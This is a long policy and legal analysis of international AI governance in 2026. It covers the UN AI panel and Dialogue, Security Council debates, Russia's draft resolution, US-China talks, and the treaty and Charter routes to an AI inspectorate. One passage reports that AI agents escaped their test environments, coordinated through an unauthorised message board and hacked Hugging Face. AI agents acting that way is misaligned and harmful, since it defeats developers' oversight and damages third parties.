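The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had spent six months consulting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs held one plenary on each of four themes: the opportunities of AI, the divide between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight. Safety therefore had about a quarter of the thematic programme, which seems to reflect the resolution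 fairly, since the resolution leans towards development.

The United States stayed away from the Dialogue's launch in September 2025 but sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to this meeting. She spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. Sending an adviser instead of a minister let the United States follow the proceedings without appearing to endorse them.

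The exclusion of military AI was first tested in the opening speech, when Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons. The exclusion applies to the Dialogue's activities, but nobody had the job of deciding whether a Secretary-General's speech counts as one. The exclusion did keep weapons out of the four thematic plenaries. Separate negotiations on autonomous weapons are moving slowly. Governments extended them to 2028 shortly before the Bridgetown summit in November, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

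The second session is due in New York in May 2027. Experts and officials who discussed the Dialogue later in July, under a rule that keeps speakers anonymous, said the Assembly had so far mandated only that session, whereas the panel had three years. The Dialogue's supporters could dispute this reading, because the resolution describes the Dialogue as annual and sets no end date. But if governments accept it, those that want the Dialogue to end need only refuse to renew it.

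### Did the brief on AI agents stay within the mandate?

When the panel presented its first report in Geneva, it was planning three thematic briefs, on AI and the environment, child safety, and how well governance instruments work. In September, as the General Assembly opened, it published a brief on AI agents and misalignment. An agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, and it is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

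The panel's mandate clearly permitted the subject, because it covers the risks of AI, the agents belonged to a private company, and they attacked a civilian target. The panel also chooses its own briefs, so it did not have to keep to its July plan.

Its method is more open to challenge. The panel is supposed to work from existing research, and an account of an event two months old looks more like an incident report. The panel must have relied on published accounts or whatever others chose to share. It seems better to count analysis of public evidence about an incident as research synthesis than to limit "research" to studies, because a panel that had to wait for academic studies of agents would usually be describing obsolete agents.

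The panel probably also kept to its rule against recommending policies. In Geneva the co-chairs had declined to recommend any, saying this would politicise the panel's evidence. Under that rule, the panel could describe how agents escaped but could not tell companies to stop training them.

A later brief came closer to recommending policy but seems to have caused less concern. On 22 November, the day before the Bridgetown summit, the panel published a brief on AI capacity-building, in which it stressed the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages. Praising a practice is close to recommending it, and Guterres cited the brief at the summit while promoting a fund for capacity-building. Few governments object to more money for testing in African languages or Caribbean creoles. The panel may therefore stray furthest from its mandate on its most popular subjects, where governments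 have little reason to complain.

Both briefs appeared just before large political meetings. No clause restricts when the panel publishes, and evidence is more useful when ministers are about to meet. But governments could come to see the panel as part of the Secretary-General's campaign. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such institutions lose authority when the balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy fails. His warning also applies to a panel that avoids every politically awkward moment, since that would also be a political choice.

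### France takes frontier AI to the Security Council

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate that September. Four years earlier, it had come up in five. On 23 September, France held a briefing in the Security Council, chaired by its foreign minister. According to the Center on International Cooperation, this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

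France argued that AI spreads dangerous expertise in order to bring a commercial technology under the Council's responsibility for international peace and security. That argument applies more clearly to a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen than to agents that escape from a laboratory by accident, but the agents had just provided the more vivid example. An escape that one government mistakes for another's attack would combine the two kinds of risk.

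Kratsios's warning against a "drift toward global governance" was about what might follow such a meeting. His worry is coherent because a briefing, a yearly dialogue and a set of "common understandings" are each hard to oppose, but together they could make a regulator look like the natural next step. A government that fears this has to object early, while each step still looks harmless.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety. He said the opposing position would help certain major powers preserve their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). He was evidently referring to the United States.

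In a harsher speech at a Council debate on AI a year earlier, Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" and described existential risk as an "ideological fixation", CSIS reported. By September 2026 he was endorsing international dialogue about such risks, but his objection to institutions had not changed.

### The fight over Russia's draft

In November the dispute moved to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions and includes every UN member. Russia, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, introduced a draft resolution whose title expressed support for the functioning of the panel and the Dialogue. The 13-paragraph draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI and called for wider access to the technology. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*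 (2026) reported that the draft also opposed a monopoly of AI by a few countries and corporations.

A UN General Assembly committee approved Russia's draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to UN figures reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian accounts give 42 abstentions and date the vote to 24 November, a day before the UN's press release. Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

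Many of the governments that opposed this text had supported the panel in February, and they objected mostly to the process. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had taken place. That process is probably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Britain said the vote proved that the text lacked consensus. Norway also voted against the text, although it had appealed for a stronger institution in September. A government can therefore want a stronger body and still oppose an attempt to steer the existing ones.

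Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed the procedural objections as pretexts and said that the real disagreement was over sharing technology and helping poorer countries. He was probably partly right, since the United States also objected to the substance of the draft, which it said favoured particular technologies and approaches. But the procedural objections had some merit. The common understandings that governments are to seek at the second Dialogue are meant to inform that review, and a resolution adopted beforehand could settle some of the questions in advance.

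Mexico voted in favour but asked for respect for the mandates that the Assembly had given the panel and the Dialogue. It apparently saw a risk that a text offered in support of the panel and the Dialogue could alter them. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

The draft also failed to unite the developing countries its sponsors spoke for. Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 members, and 79 countries voted for the draft, so at least 55 of the bloc's members did not vote for it.

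The Assembly's plenary was due to consider the draft in December. No report of a result had appeared by 4 December, but the plenary usually confirms what its committees approve because the same states vote in both. The Assembly can change terms of reference without consensus, even if it adopted them by consensus. In August 2025, governments that cared about the limits on the panel and Dialogue negotiated a text that everyone could accept, but fifteen months later 57 of them could not stop a majority from adding another text.

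### Washington and Beijing

The United States opposes UN governance of AI, but not international cooperation in general. CSIS explains that the Trump administration wants other countries to adopt American AI systems and standards. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticised international efforts for favouring "burdensome regulations" and made it policy to counter Chinese influence in governance bodies. The administration also convenes governments at meetings where it sets the agenda. In June 2026 it held the second summit of Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, where 34 other countries joined it in a statement on the opportunities of AI.

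China published its own action plan three days after the American one, and named the UN as the main forum for AI governance. It presents itself as the ally of developing countries and has warned against leaving AI governance to a club of wealthy nations. CSIS reads this as an attempt to blunt American leadership and win influence, since rules made by international consensus would dilute Washington's. Even if that is right, China may be sincere, and it has held this position fairly consistently since Bletchley. But its founding of WAICO in Shanghai suggests that it does not want to depend on the UN alone.

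The two governments nevertheless agreed to talk. On 25 September 2026, two days after the Council briefing, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and mention a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's statement does not use it.

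The two names probably do little harm, because both governments know which dialogue they mean. The lack of a definition of "incident" is more serious. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side. If an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese power company's network without anyone ordering it to, the channel would help only if American officials thought the event worth reporting and Chinese officials believed them.

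On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described exchanges on evaluating models before release and on keeping humans in control, but did not say whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi had spoken more generally of keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. It is unclear whether the leaders'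 meeting was the exchange promised for November.

Even so, the two presidents had discussed military AI, which the UN panel and Dialogue are not allowed to do. This was possible partly because the two countries' dialogue is loosely defined. Neither announcement gave it a voting procedure, a secretariat or any power to bind either side, so neither government has much reason to fear that it will drift towards global governance. Other countries are not included, although an accident involving American or Chinese systems could easily affect them.

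### Appeals from Paris, Bridgetown and London

Other conveners tried to add commitments without setting up a body. On 9 November 2026 France gathered signatures for the Paris Call for AI Security. President Emmanuel Macron later said the signatories included 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, he argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to enter markets, allAfrica reported. If the EU required this, European law and the size of the European market would give a voluntary text force without a new organisation or American consent.

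Two news reports give different versions of the appeal Guterres made from Bridgetown on 23 November. UN News quoted him as asking states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks. In Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, he asked them to develop one within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight". A government can agree to begin discussions and ignore the deadline. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Guterres said the UN has the legitimacy to lead this work because it is the only body in which the whole world is represented.

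The summit's legitimacy did not bring commitments. The hosts' closing statement was a political call with no firm funding, according to the Berliner Zeitung, which found no evidence of pledges from Washington or Beijing. Guterres hopes for about three billion dollars in initial pledges to his capacity-building fund, but the statement names no donors. Although the organisers had planned no negotiated outcome, the summit did strengthen the political case for a more powerful body. Prime Minister Mottley said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, Xinhua reported.

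Mottley would also make it a condition of sale that buyers of AI services can cut off a model in an emergency, a protection a small state might want for itself. A government could write this into a contract without convening anyone, but it would need enough bargaining power to make a frontier company accept it, and Barbados alone probably lacks that power.

Britain will set the G20's agenda when it holds the presidency in 2027. Burnham wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit that November. It would commit them to human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. The United States and China are already members, so Britain would have to persuade them to accept the text but not to join a new forum. Either could still refuse, as Britain did when it attended the Paris summit but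 declined to sign the declaration.

King Charles III has no authority to make AI policy, but he gathered leading AI companies twice within three months. On 4 December, representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the publication of ten principles, which include human control and refer to "potential existential risks". In WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centered AI attributes the king's ability to convene them to royal glamour and to Britain's position outside the contest between the United States and China. This kind of prestige gives nobody the right to check what the companies do afterwards.

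### What companies have gained

Companies attended Bletchley as guests and signed their own commitments in Seoul. In 2026, governments included them in discussions that had mostly been among states. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to a working lunch with G7 leaders in June, a step that Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. In July, the International Telecommunication Union started the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include heads of state, UN officials and executives such as Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chief executives addressed the Security Council in September, and Microsoft executive Frederick Humphries spoke to it in November about how fast attackers now exploit security flaws.

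Companies have sometimes attended meetings that their own government would not. Microsoft and Meta both spoke at the launch of the Global Dialogue in 2025, which the United States did not attend. Microsoft called for help for countries with less capacity, while Meta encouraged others to follow the American action plan. A convener without the US government's participation can still get some of the expertise it needs from American companies, but it cannot assume that they will disagree with their government.

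None of this gives companies a vote in the Assembly or the Council. They still have considerable standing in practice, because they know things about their models that governments cannot easily find out and because a safety agreement that leading developers ignored would achieve little. Their legitimacy is more doubtful. CSIS notes that their role as gatekeepers of the technology unsettles some governments in the Global South. Company leaders signed the Paris Call, for example, alongside presidents and prime ministers, who in most countries at least answer to an electorate or a parliament.

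Companies also disagree about how fast to develop AI. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reported that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slower pace, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. A convener therefore influences the advice it gets from industry by choosing which companies to invite. The king's second gathering included companies from both camps, but the Security Council heard in September from the heads of two companies that favour a slowdown.

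### A short record

Just over three years passed between Bletchley and the publication of the king's principles. The UN panel first met on 3 March 2026, so its record covers about nine months. This record shows which meetings governments will attend and what they object to, but it is too short to show whether the limits on the panel hold. The resolution forbids the panel from making recommendations, but the panel may also have avoided them in its first year because, as a new body, it needs money and cooperation.

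A government's position can change quickly. The United States signed the declaration at Bletchley but, after a change of president, refused to sign the one in Paris fifteen months later. Any international body on frontier AI would outlast several administrations, so its founders cannot assume that the governments supervising it will be the ones that agreed to its mandate.

Events in 2027 should provide more telling evidence. The second Dialogue meets in New York in May, and its co-chairs are supposed to find common understandings among governments that split 79 to 57 over a text supporting the Dialogue. From September, the Assembly may reconsider the terms of reference of both bodies.

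## The legal rules on who may call states together

International law has no general rule on who may convene states. Any government may invite others, and those it invites may decline. Finland and Norway needed nobody's permission to launch their appeal, and they would need none to host a conference on an AI treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main text on treaty-making, recognises every state's capacity to conclude treaties and sets rules for how delegates adopt a text, but it has no rule on invitations. A convener needs a specific legal right only if it wants to act through an existing organisation or bind states that have not agreed.

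### Adopting a treaty and consenting to it

Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, all the states that draw up a treaty must normally consent to the adoption of its text. At an international conference, however, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. If 90 states voted at a conference on frontier AI, 60 could adopt a text over the objections of the other 30. A government that expects to be among the 30 has reason to press for a consensus rule at the start, but that rule would also need 60 votes.

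Adopting a treaty settles only its wording. Even the 60 states that voted for the text must still accept its duties separately, usually by ratification. In the meantime, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose unless it makes clear that it will not join. Acceptance can take years. The Vienna Convention was adopted in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 35 requires the outside state to accept any obligation expressly and in writing, so attending the conference would not be enough. A treaty rule can also bind outside states if it becomes customary law, which grows out of what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. States have no such practice of opening AI laboratories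 to foreign inspectors.

Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, all states that have consented to a treaty may take part in negotiating an amendment, and the amendment binds only those that accept it. A state that had joined an AI body limited to publishing reports would therefore not have to admit inspectors because the other members later agreed to do so. But this is only a default rule, and a founding treaty can let a majority bind every member. A cautious government should read the amendment clause of any new AI body as closely as the list of its powers. It should also object early if the body starts to exceed its mandate, because Article 31 requires those interpreting a treaty to consider later practice that shows the parties' agreement on its meaning.

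### The General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council

The United Nations Charter lets the General Assembly discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations on it (Article 10). The Assembly may also start studies and recommend ways to develop international law (Article 13), propose peaceful ways to adjust situations that threaten the general welfare or friendly relations (Article 14), and create subsidiary organs (Article 22). These powers are broad enough for convening states. The Assembly called the Vienna conference through resolutions in 1966 and 1967, and Article 22 is presumably the basis for the AI panel.

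Two provisions protect the Security Council's role. The Assembly must refer any question of peace and security that requires action to the Council (Article 11). While the Council is dealing with a dispute, the Assembly may not make recommendations on it unless the Council asks (Article 12).

Most Assembly decisions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, but "important questions", which include budgets and recommendations on peace and security, need two-thirds. The threshold could decide whether an AI text passes. Russia's draft won 79 votes to 57 in committee in November 2026, or 58% excluding abstentions. That would be enough for an ordinary resolution in the plenary but not for a recommendation on peace and security. Sponsors who lack a two-thirds majority therefore have reason to present AI as a development issue, while their opponents have reason to present it as a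 security issue.

The Assembly can make its members pay for the UN's work, but it cannot order a state to regulate a company. It approves the UN budget and divides the cost among members, and a member that falls two years behind on its payments can lose its vote. By a two-thirds vote, the Assembly could make a state help fund an AI office even if that state objected to the office and refused to admit its staff.

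The Economic and Social Council, whose 54 member states are elected by the Assembly, offers an easier way to call a treaty conference. Under Article 62 it can prepare draft conventions for the Assembly and, following UN rules, call international conferences on economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related matters. It decides by a simple majority of members present and voting, without a veto, so 28 states are enough even if all 54 vote. A conference on AI in medicine would clearly fit this scope. One on controlling the most capable models would fit only if its conveners stressed economic or health effects, and one on military AI would not fit. Any resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

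### The Secretary-General and a Charter review

Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General may bring to the Security Council's attention any matter he thinks may threaten international peace and security. He needs no state's permission, but he cannot make the Council act. He also cannot call a special session of the General Assembly himself, because a majority of UN members or the Security Council has to request one. When Guterres called the Bridgetown summit with Barbados, he relied on the standing of his office, since Article 99 gives him no power to summon governments.

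A conference to review the UN Charter could in theory produce much more. Under Article 109, two-thirds of all UN members (129 of 193) and any nine of the Security Council's 15 members can together call one, and no state can veto the call. The conference can recommend changes to the Charter by a two-thirds vote. The changes take effect for every member once two-thirds of the members have ratified them, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). Any one of the five could therefore block the changes, even if it had been outvoted on holding the conference. The Assembly and the Council considered such a conference in 1955, but none followed.

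### Why nine votes can put AI on the Security Council's agenda

Under Article 27, the Security Council can make procedural decisions with the votes of any nine members. All other decisions need nine votes and the agreement of all five permanent members, so each of the five has a veto. In practice, a permanent member that abstains does not block a decision.

Putting an item on the agenda is procedural because it commits the Council only to a discussion. *Procedural Vote*, a guide by the research organisation Security Council Report, describes how in the early years members sometimes voted on whether a matter was procedural before voting on the matter itself. Over time they came to accept that agenda items, meetings and invitations to speakers are procedural.

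A permanent member can therefore lose a vote on whether to discuss its own conduct. In January 2022, the United States asked for a meeting on Russian troops at the Ukrainian border. *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, by Sievers and Daws, records that Russia demanded a vote on the agenda and lost by ten votes to two, with three abstentions. The paper counts 32 procedural votes between 2000 and August 2025, 19 of them on whether to adopt the agenda. Adopting the agenda is the first step in any formal meeting, so a member that wants to stop the meeting usually objects at that point.

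The nine-vote threshold can still stop a meeting. In 2018, only eight members supported a briefing on Syria by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, so the Council did not hold it, although he spoke to members informally straight afterwards. In March 2024, Russia proposed a meeting on the anniversary of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. No member voted against it, but it failed because 12 abstained. To stop France's briefing on frontier AI in September 2026, the United States would have needed six other members to vote against it or abstain.

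In 1949, the UN General Assembly recommended that the Security Council treat the creation of subsidiary organs as a procedural matter, to which the veto does not apply. On that view, nine Council members could set up a committee on frontier AI over an American or Chinese objection. The committee could hold hearings and write reports, but giving it the power to issue orders to states would require a substantive decision, which any permanent member could veto.

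The UN Security Council can make binding decisions because UN members have given it primary responsibility for peace and security (Article 24) and agreed to carry out its decisions (Article 25). Before it can impose measures, it must determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It can then order steps short of force, such as cutting trade or communications (Article 41). Some members approach AI cautiously. In December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece promised to keep following AI's implications for the Council's work but took no position on AI governance, as the Stimson Center notes.

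### Resolution 1540 and the objection that the Council was legislating

The UN Security Council has occasionally imposed general duties on every state. It adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)* under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to the peace. To keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors, the resolution requires all states to refuse such groups any support, pass and enforce laws against their activities, and control related materials within their territory and at their borders.

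The duties had no end date and did not depend on any particular conflict. This was a recent development, as Marschik explains in *The Security Council as World Legislator* (2005). In the 1990s, the Council set up tribunals and drew borders, but only in response to particular conflicts. It first created general duties in Resolution 1373, on terrorism, which it adopted in September 2001, after the 11 September attacks.

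Resolution 1540 took longer. President George W. Bush called for it in September 2003. According to Arms Control Today, American officials spent nearly three months on a draft, three more months persuading the other permanent members, and a final month persuading the rest of the Council. They wanted a vote before the Council's presidency passed to Pakistan in May 2004.

Pakistan was one of the main critics. Its ambassador, Munir Akram, asked in the UN Security Council's debate on 22 April whether the Council had any right to prescribe legislation to member states. He argued that the danger was real but not imminent, and therefore not a threat to the peace under Article 39. India's representative worried that the Council would upset its balance of power with the Assembly if it both wrote the rules and monitored them, and asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" South Africa warned that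 the draft might affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics, because it had no list of controlled items and many of the materials also have civilian uses. A resolution on "dangerous AI models" would have the same problem unless it defined them.

Spain, a sponsor, did not dispute the description. Its ambassador said the Council should seek consensus because it was legislating for the entire international community, according to the United Nations' *Concerns over Draft’s Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent*. France said the Council set the goals and left each state to choose its own penalties and measures. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal, but said that negotiating one could take years and that the threat was urgent.

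France's answer is only partly convincing, because a parliament that must ban certain conduct has lost some of its freedom even if it can choose the penalty. "Legislation" seems a fair word for what the Council did. That does not mean the Council acted unlawfully, since UN members had agreed to carry out its decisions. Whether a court would review such a decision is a separate question. The objection is stronger as a complaint about legitimacy, because 15 governments, five of them with permanent seats and vetoes, made rules for all the others.

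The sponsors revised the draft three times, and the Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April. Pakistan voted in favour but maintained that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" (Pakistan Mission to the UN, *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*). Wang (2025) argues in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* that the Council has no general power to legislate, although its legislative resolutions still bind states. Wang also finds that the Council has largely refrained from adopting such resolutions in the past decade, so supporters of one on AI could not assume that the Council would adopt it.

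The resolution set up a committee of all the Council's members, for no more than two years, to report on how states were carrying out their duties, and asked governments to send the committee their own accounts. It created no inspectorate and left the responsibilities of the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies unchanged. During the debate, New Zealand called the draft a stopgap and said that a full system of verification would be very hard to set up through a Council resolution. Britain said that any enforcement action in another country would require a new decision. The committee outlasted its two-year limit, and Wang cites a report it produced in 2016, ten years after its first term should have ended.

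### Existing organisations and private conveners

An international organisation can convene its members on subjects that its founding treaty covers. Article 57 of the UN Charter describes the UN's specialised agencies as bodies whose "basic instruments" define their responsibilities. The World Health Organization could invite health ministries to discuss AI systems that help to design pathogens. It would find it much harder to justify a meeting on AI systems that break into banks, even if the same model could do both. Frontier AI overlaps with the fields of many organisations, so several could convene states on part of the subject, but none has an obvious claim to all of it.

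Article 59 addresses such gaps by requiring the UN, where appropriate, to start negotiations among the states concerned to create new specialised agencies for its economic and social purposes. President Stubb's idea of a new agency could begin this way, but governments would still have to negotiate a founding treaty, and each would decide whether to join. If they negotiated it inside an existing organisation, that organisation's rules would still apply under Article 5 of the Vienna Convention, and these might be stricter or looser than a two-thirds vote.

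Private bodies are free to invite anyone, so a foundation could draft a treaty with ministers, scientists and company leaders. It could not make the text binding on any state, because the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as an agreement between states, and only people who represent a state can conclude one on its behalf. A signature by someone without that authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

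Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can represent their states without special papers. If three foreign ministers at the foundation's meeting signed a text that they intended as a treaty, it could bind their countries because the ministers consented to it, not because the foundation invited them. Companies cannot become parties to a treaty just because the convener holds high office. King Charles III is a head of state, but the AI principles he published with Nvidia and OpenAI could not be a treaty with those companies.

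Private groups can still influence what governments do. Article 71 of the UN Charter lets the Economic and Social Council consult non-governmental organisations. A company can also accept duties by contract, including a duty to admit an outside inspector.

### An inspectorate and a closed laboratory

The table shows how far each route would get governments that want an international inspectorate with the power to enter a laboratory, examine the models in training there and read the test records. In this example, the state where the laboratory is located objects.

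| Route | Votes needed | What it could provide | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference called by any state | Two-thirds of states voting, unless they choose another rule | A treaty that opens its parties' laboratories | The objecting state does not join |
| General Assembly | A majority of those voting; two-thirds for budgets or peace and security | An office with inspectors and money | The office can only ask for access |
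| Economic and Social Council | A majority of those voting | A draft treaty and a conference to adopt it | The objecting state does not join |
| Secretary-General | None | A warning to the Security Council | He cannot order anyone to admit inspectors |
| Security Council debate | Nine, with no veto | Public pressure on the state | A debate creates no duty |
| Binding Security Council decision | Nine, with no permanent member against | A duty to admit inspectors | A permanent member vetoes it, or the state defies it |
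| Charter review conference | Two-thirds at the conference, then ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including the permanent five | An inspectorate with rights in every member state | One permanent member does not ratify |
| Existing organisation | Those in its founding treaty | Inspections that the treaty already allows | Its treaty gives it no right to enter AI laboratories |
| Private body | None | Inspection under a contract with the company | The state forbids it |

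The answer depends heavily on where the laboratory is. If it were in Canada, which has no veto, the Security Council could require Canada to let the inspectors in, as it required Iraq to open its weapons sites after the 1991 Gulf War. Canada could not rely on the Charter's protection for domestic affairs (Article 2(7)), which does not prevent enforcement measures under Chapter VII. But the Council would first have to determine that there was a threat to the peace. That would be easier if the laboratory's model had already helped someone to attack another country. If the company were only training a stronger model, Pakistan's argument about imminence would apply. If Canada then refused to admit the inspectors, the Council would have to vote again on sanctions or force.

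If the laboratory were in the United States or China, the government could veto the decision. Supporters of the inspectorate might try to avoid the veto by using Article 34, which allows the Council to investigate disputes and situations that could cause international friction. That article is in Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions under that chapter. An American or Chinese government would presumably reply that there was no dispute, only a "situation", and insist on voting. Even if it lost that argument, Article 34 does not expressly give investigators a right to enter a building.

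The Council could take a less intrusive approach, modeled on Resolution 1540, and require every state to inspect its own AI laboratories and report the results. Governments might accept this more readily because no foreign inspectors would enter their countries. But the inspectors would work for the same government that had objected to outside scrutiny, and a permanent member could veto this resolution too.

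States that wanted stronger inspections could also start with a treaty among themselves and put pressure on states outside it. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention prevents them from imposing a duty on other states, but it does not require them to trade with those states. If the parties included the main suppliers of advanced chips, they could limit chip sales to countries that admitted inspectors, as far as their trade agreements allowed. An objecting state would remain legally free to refuse, but its companies might press it to join.

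## Court rulings on when an international body exceeds its powers

A founding treaty cannot cover everything its organisation will want to do. An AI inspectorate whose treaty lets it read test records would soon have to decide whether it may also interview the engineers who ran the tests. Lawyers apply two opposed principles to such questions. Under the principle of *attributed powers*, an organisation has only the powers its founders gave it, so the inspectors should ask for an amendment. The principle of *implied powers* may let them hold the interviews without one, because their task requires it.

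The UN's main court in The Hague developed most of the law on both principles, largely in advisory opinions. These answer legal questions from UN organs and agencies, rather than settling cases between states as judgments do.

### Powers that a task requires

In September 1948, gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. That December, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to UN staff, for the UN's own losses and on behalf of the victims. Governments normally bring such claims for their citizens, and the UN Charter does not mention claims by the UN.

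In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice first concluded that the UN could hold legal rights against states, because its members had given it its own organs and tasks and had promised to assist it. The court added that this did not make the UN a "super-state". A state has all the rights that international law recognises, whereas an organisation's rights depend on its purposes and functions, as stated or implied in its founding documents and developed in practice.

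All 15 judges agreed that the UN could claim for its own losses, because it could not do its work if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together whenever a state wronged it. By 11 votes to 4, they also held that it could claim on behalf of victims. The majority reasoned that the UN sends people into dangerous places, that a victim's own government may have no legal ground for a claim or no wish to make one, and that staff who relied on their governments for protection would be less independent of them. The majority therefore concluded that the UN had this power "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

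Israel had not yet joined the UN, so the Court also had to decide whether the UN could bring a claim against a non-member. It held that 50 states, the vast majority of the international community at the time, could create an organisation whose legal existence outsiders had to accept. WAICO's 38 founding members could not easily make the same argument. The ruling also did not let members impose new duties on outsiders, because the judges assumed that the state facing the claim had already broken an obligation.

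One of the dissenters, the American judge Green Hackworth, would have implied a power only from another power stated in an organisation's founding text, whereas the majority implied it from the UN's functions as a whole. The difference is large in practice because founding texts usually describe an organisation's functions more broadly than its powers.

### The World Health Organization and nuclear weapons

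In May 1993 the World Health Assembly, in which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) vote, asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three, in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996).

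A UN agency may ask for an opinion only on a legal question that arises within its own activities. The Court accepted that the question was legal, though also political, but found that it did not arise within the WHO's activities. It read the 22 functions in the WHO's constitution as allowing the organisation to study and prepare for the health effects of nuclear weapons. But doctors would have to treat the same injuries whether or not the attack was lawful, so a ruling on legality would not change what the WHO had to do. The Assembly had argued that prevention was the only real remedy for a nuclear attack and that prevention required clarity about the law. The judges replied that the WHO could work on prevention only through the functions in its constitution.

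The International Court of Justice called the underlying rule the "principle of speciality". States have a general competence, while an organisation has only the powers its members gave it to promote their common interests. The judges confirmed that organisations also have implied powers, but did not think the WHO's purposes necessarily implied the power to address the legality of weapons. They also reasoned that states had left disarmament and the use of force to the UN itself, and that this division of work within the UN system would mean very little if an agency could take up the legality of any weapon that affected its objectives.

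The Health Assembly had followed its voting rules, and the UN General Assembly had welcomed the request. Neither point persuaded the Court, which held that a correct vote does not make a decision valid if it is beyond the organisation's powers. Members of an AI body who lose a vote could therefore still argue that the majority had no power to decide the matter, provided a court would hear the case.

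On the same day that the court rejected the WHO's request, it answered a similar question about nuclear weapons from the General Assembly. Giving one body a narrow scope may simply send a subject to another body with a wider one. For example, the UN's AI panel is not allowed to deal with military AI, but the Security Council is.

### The presumption that a body has acted lawfully

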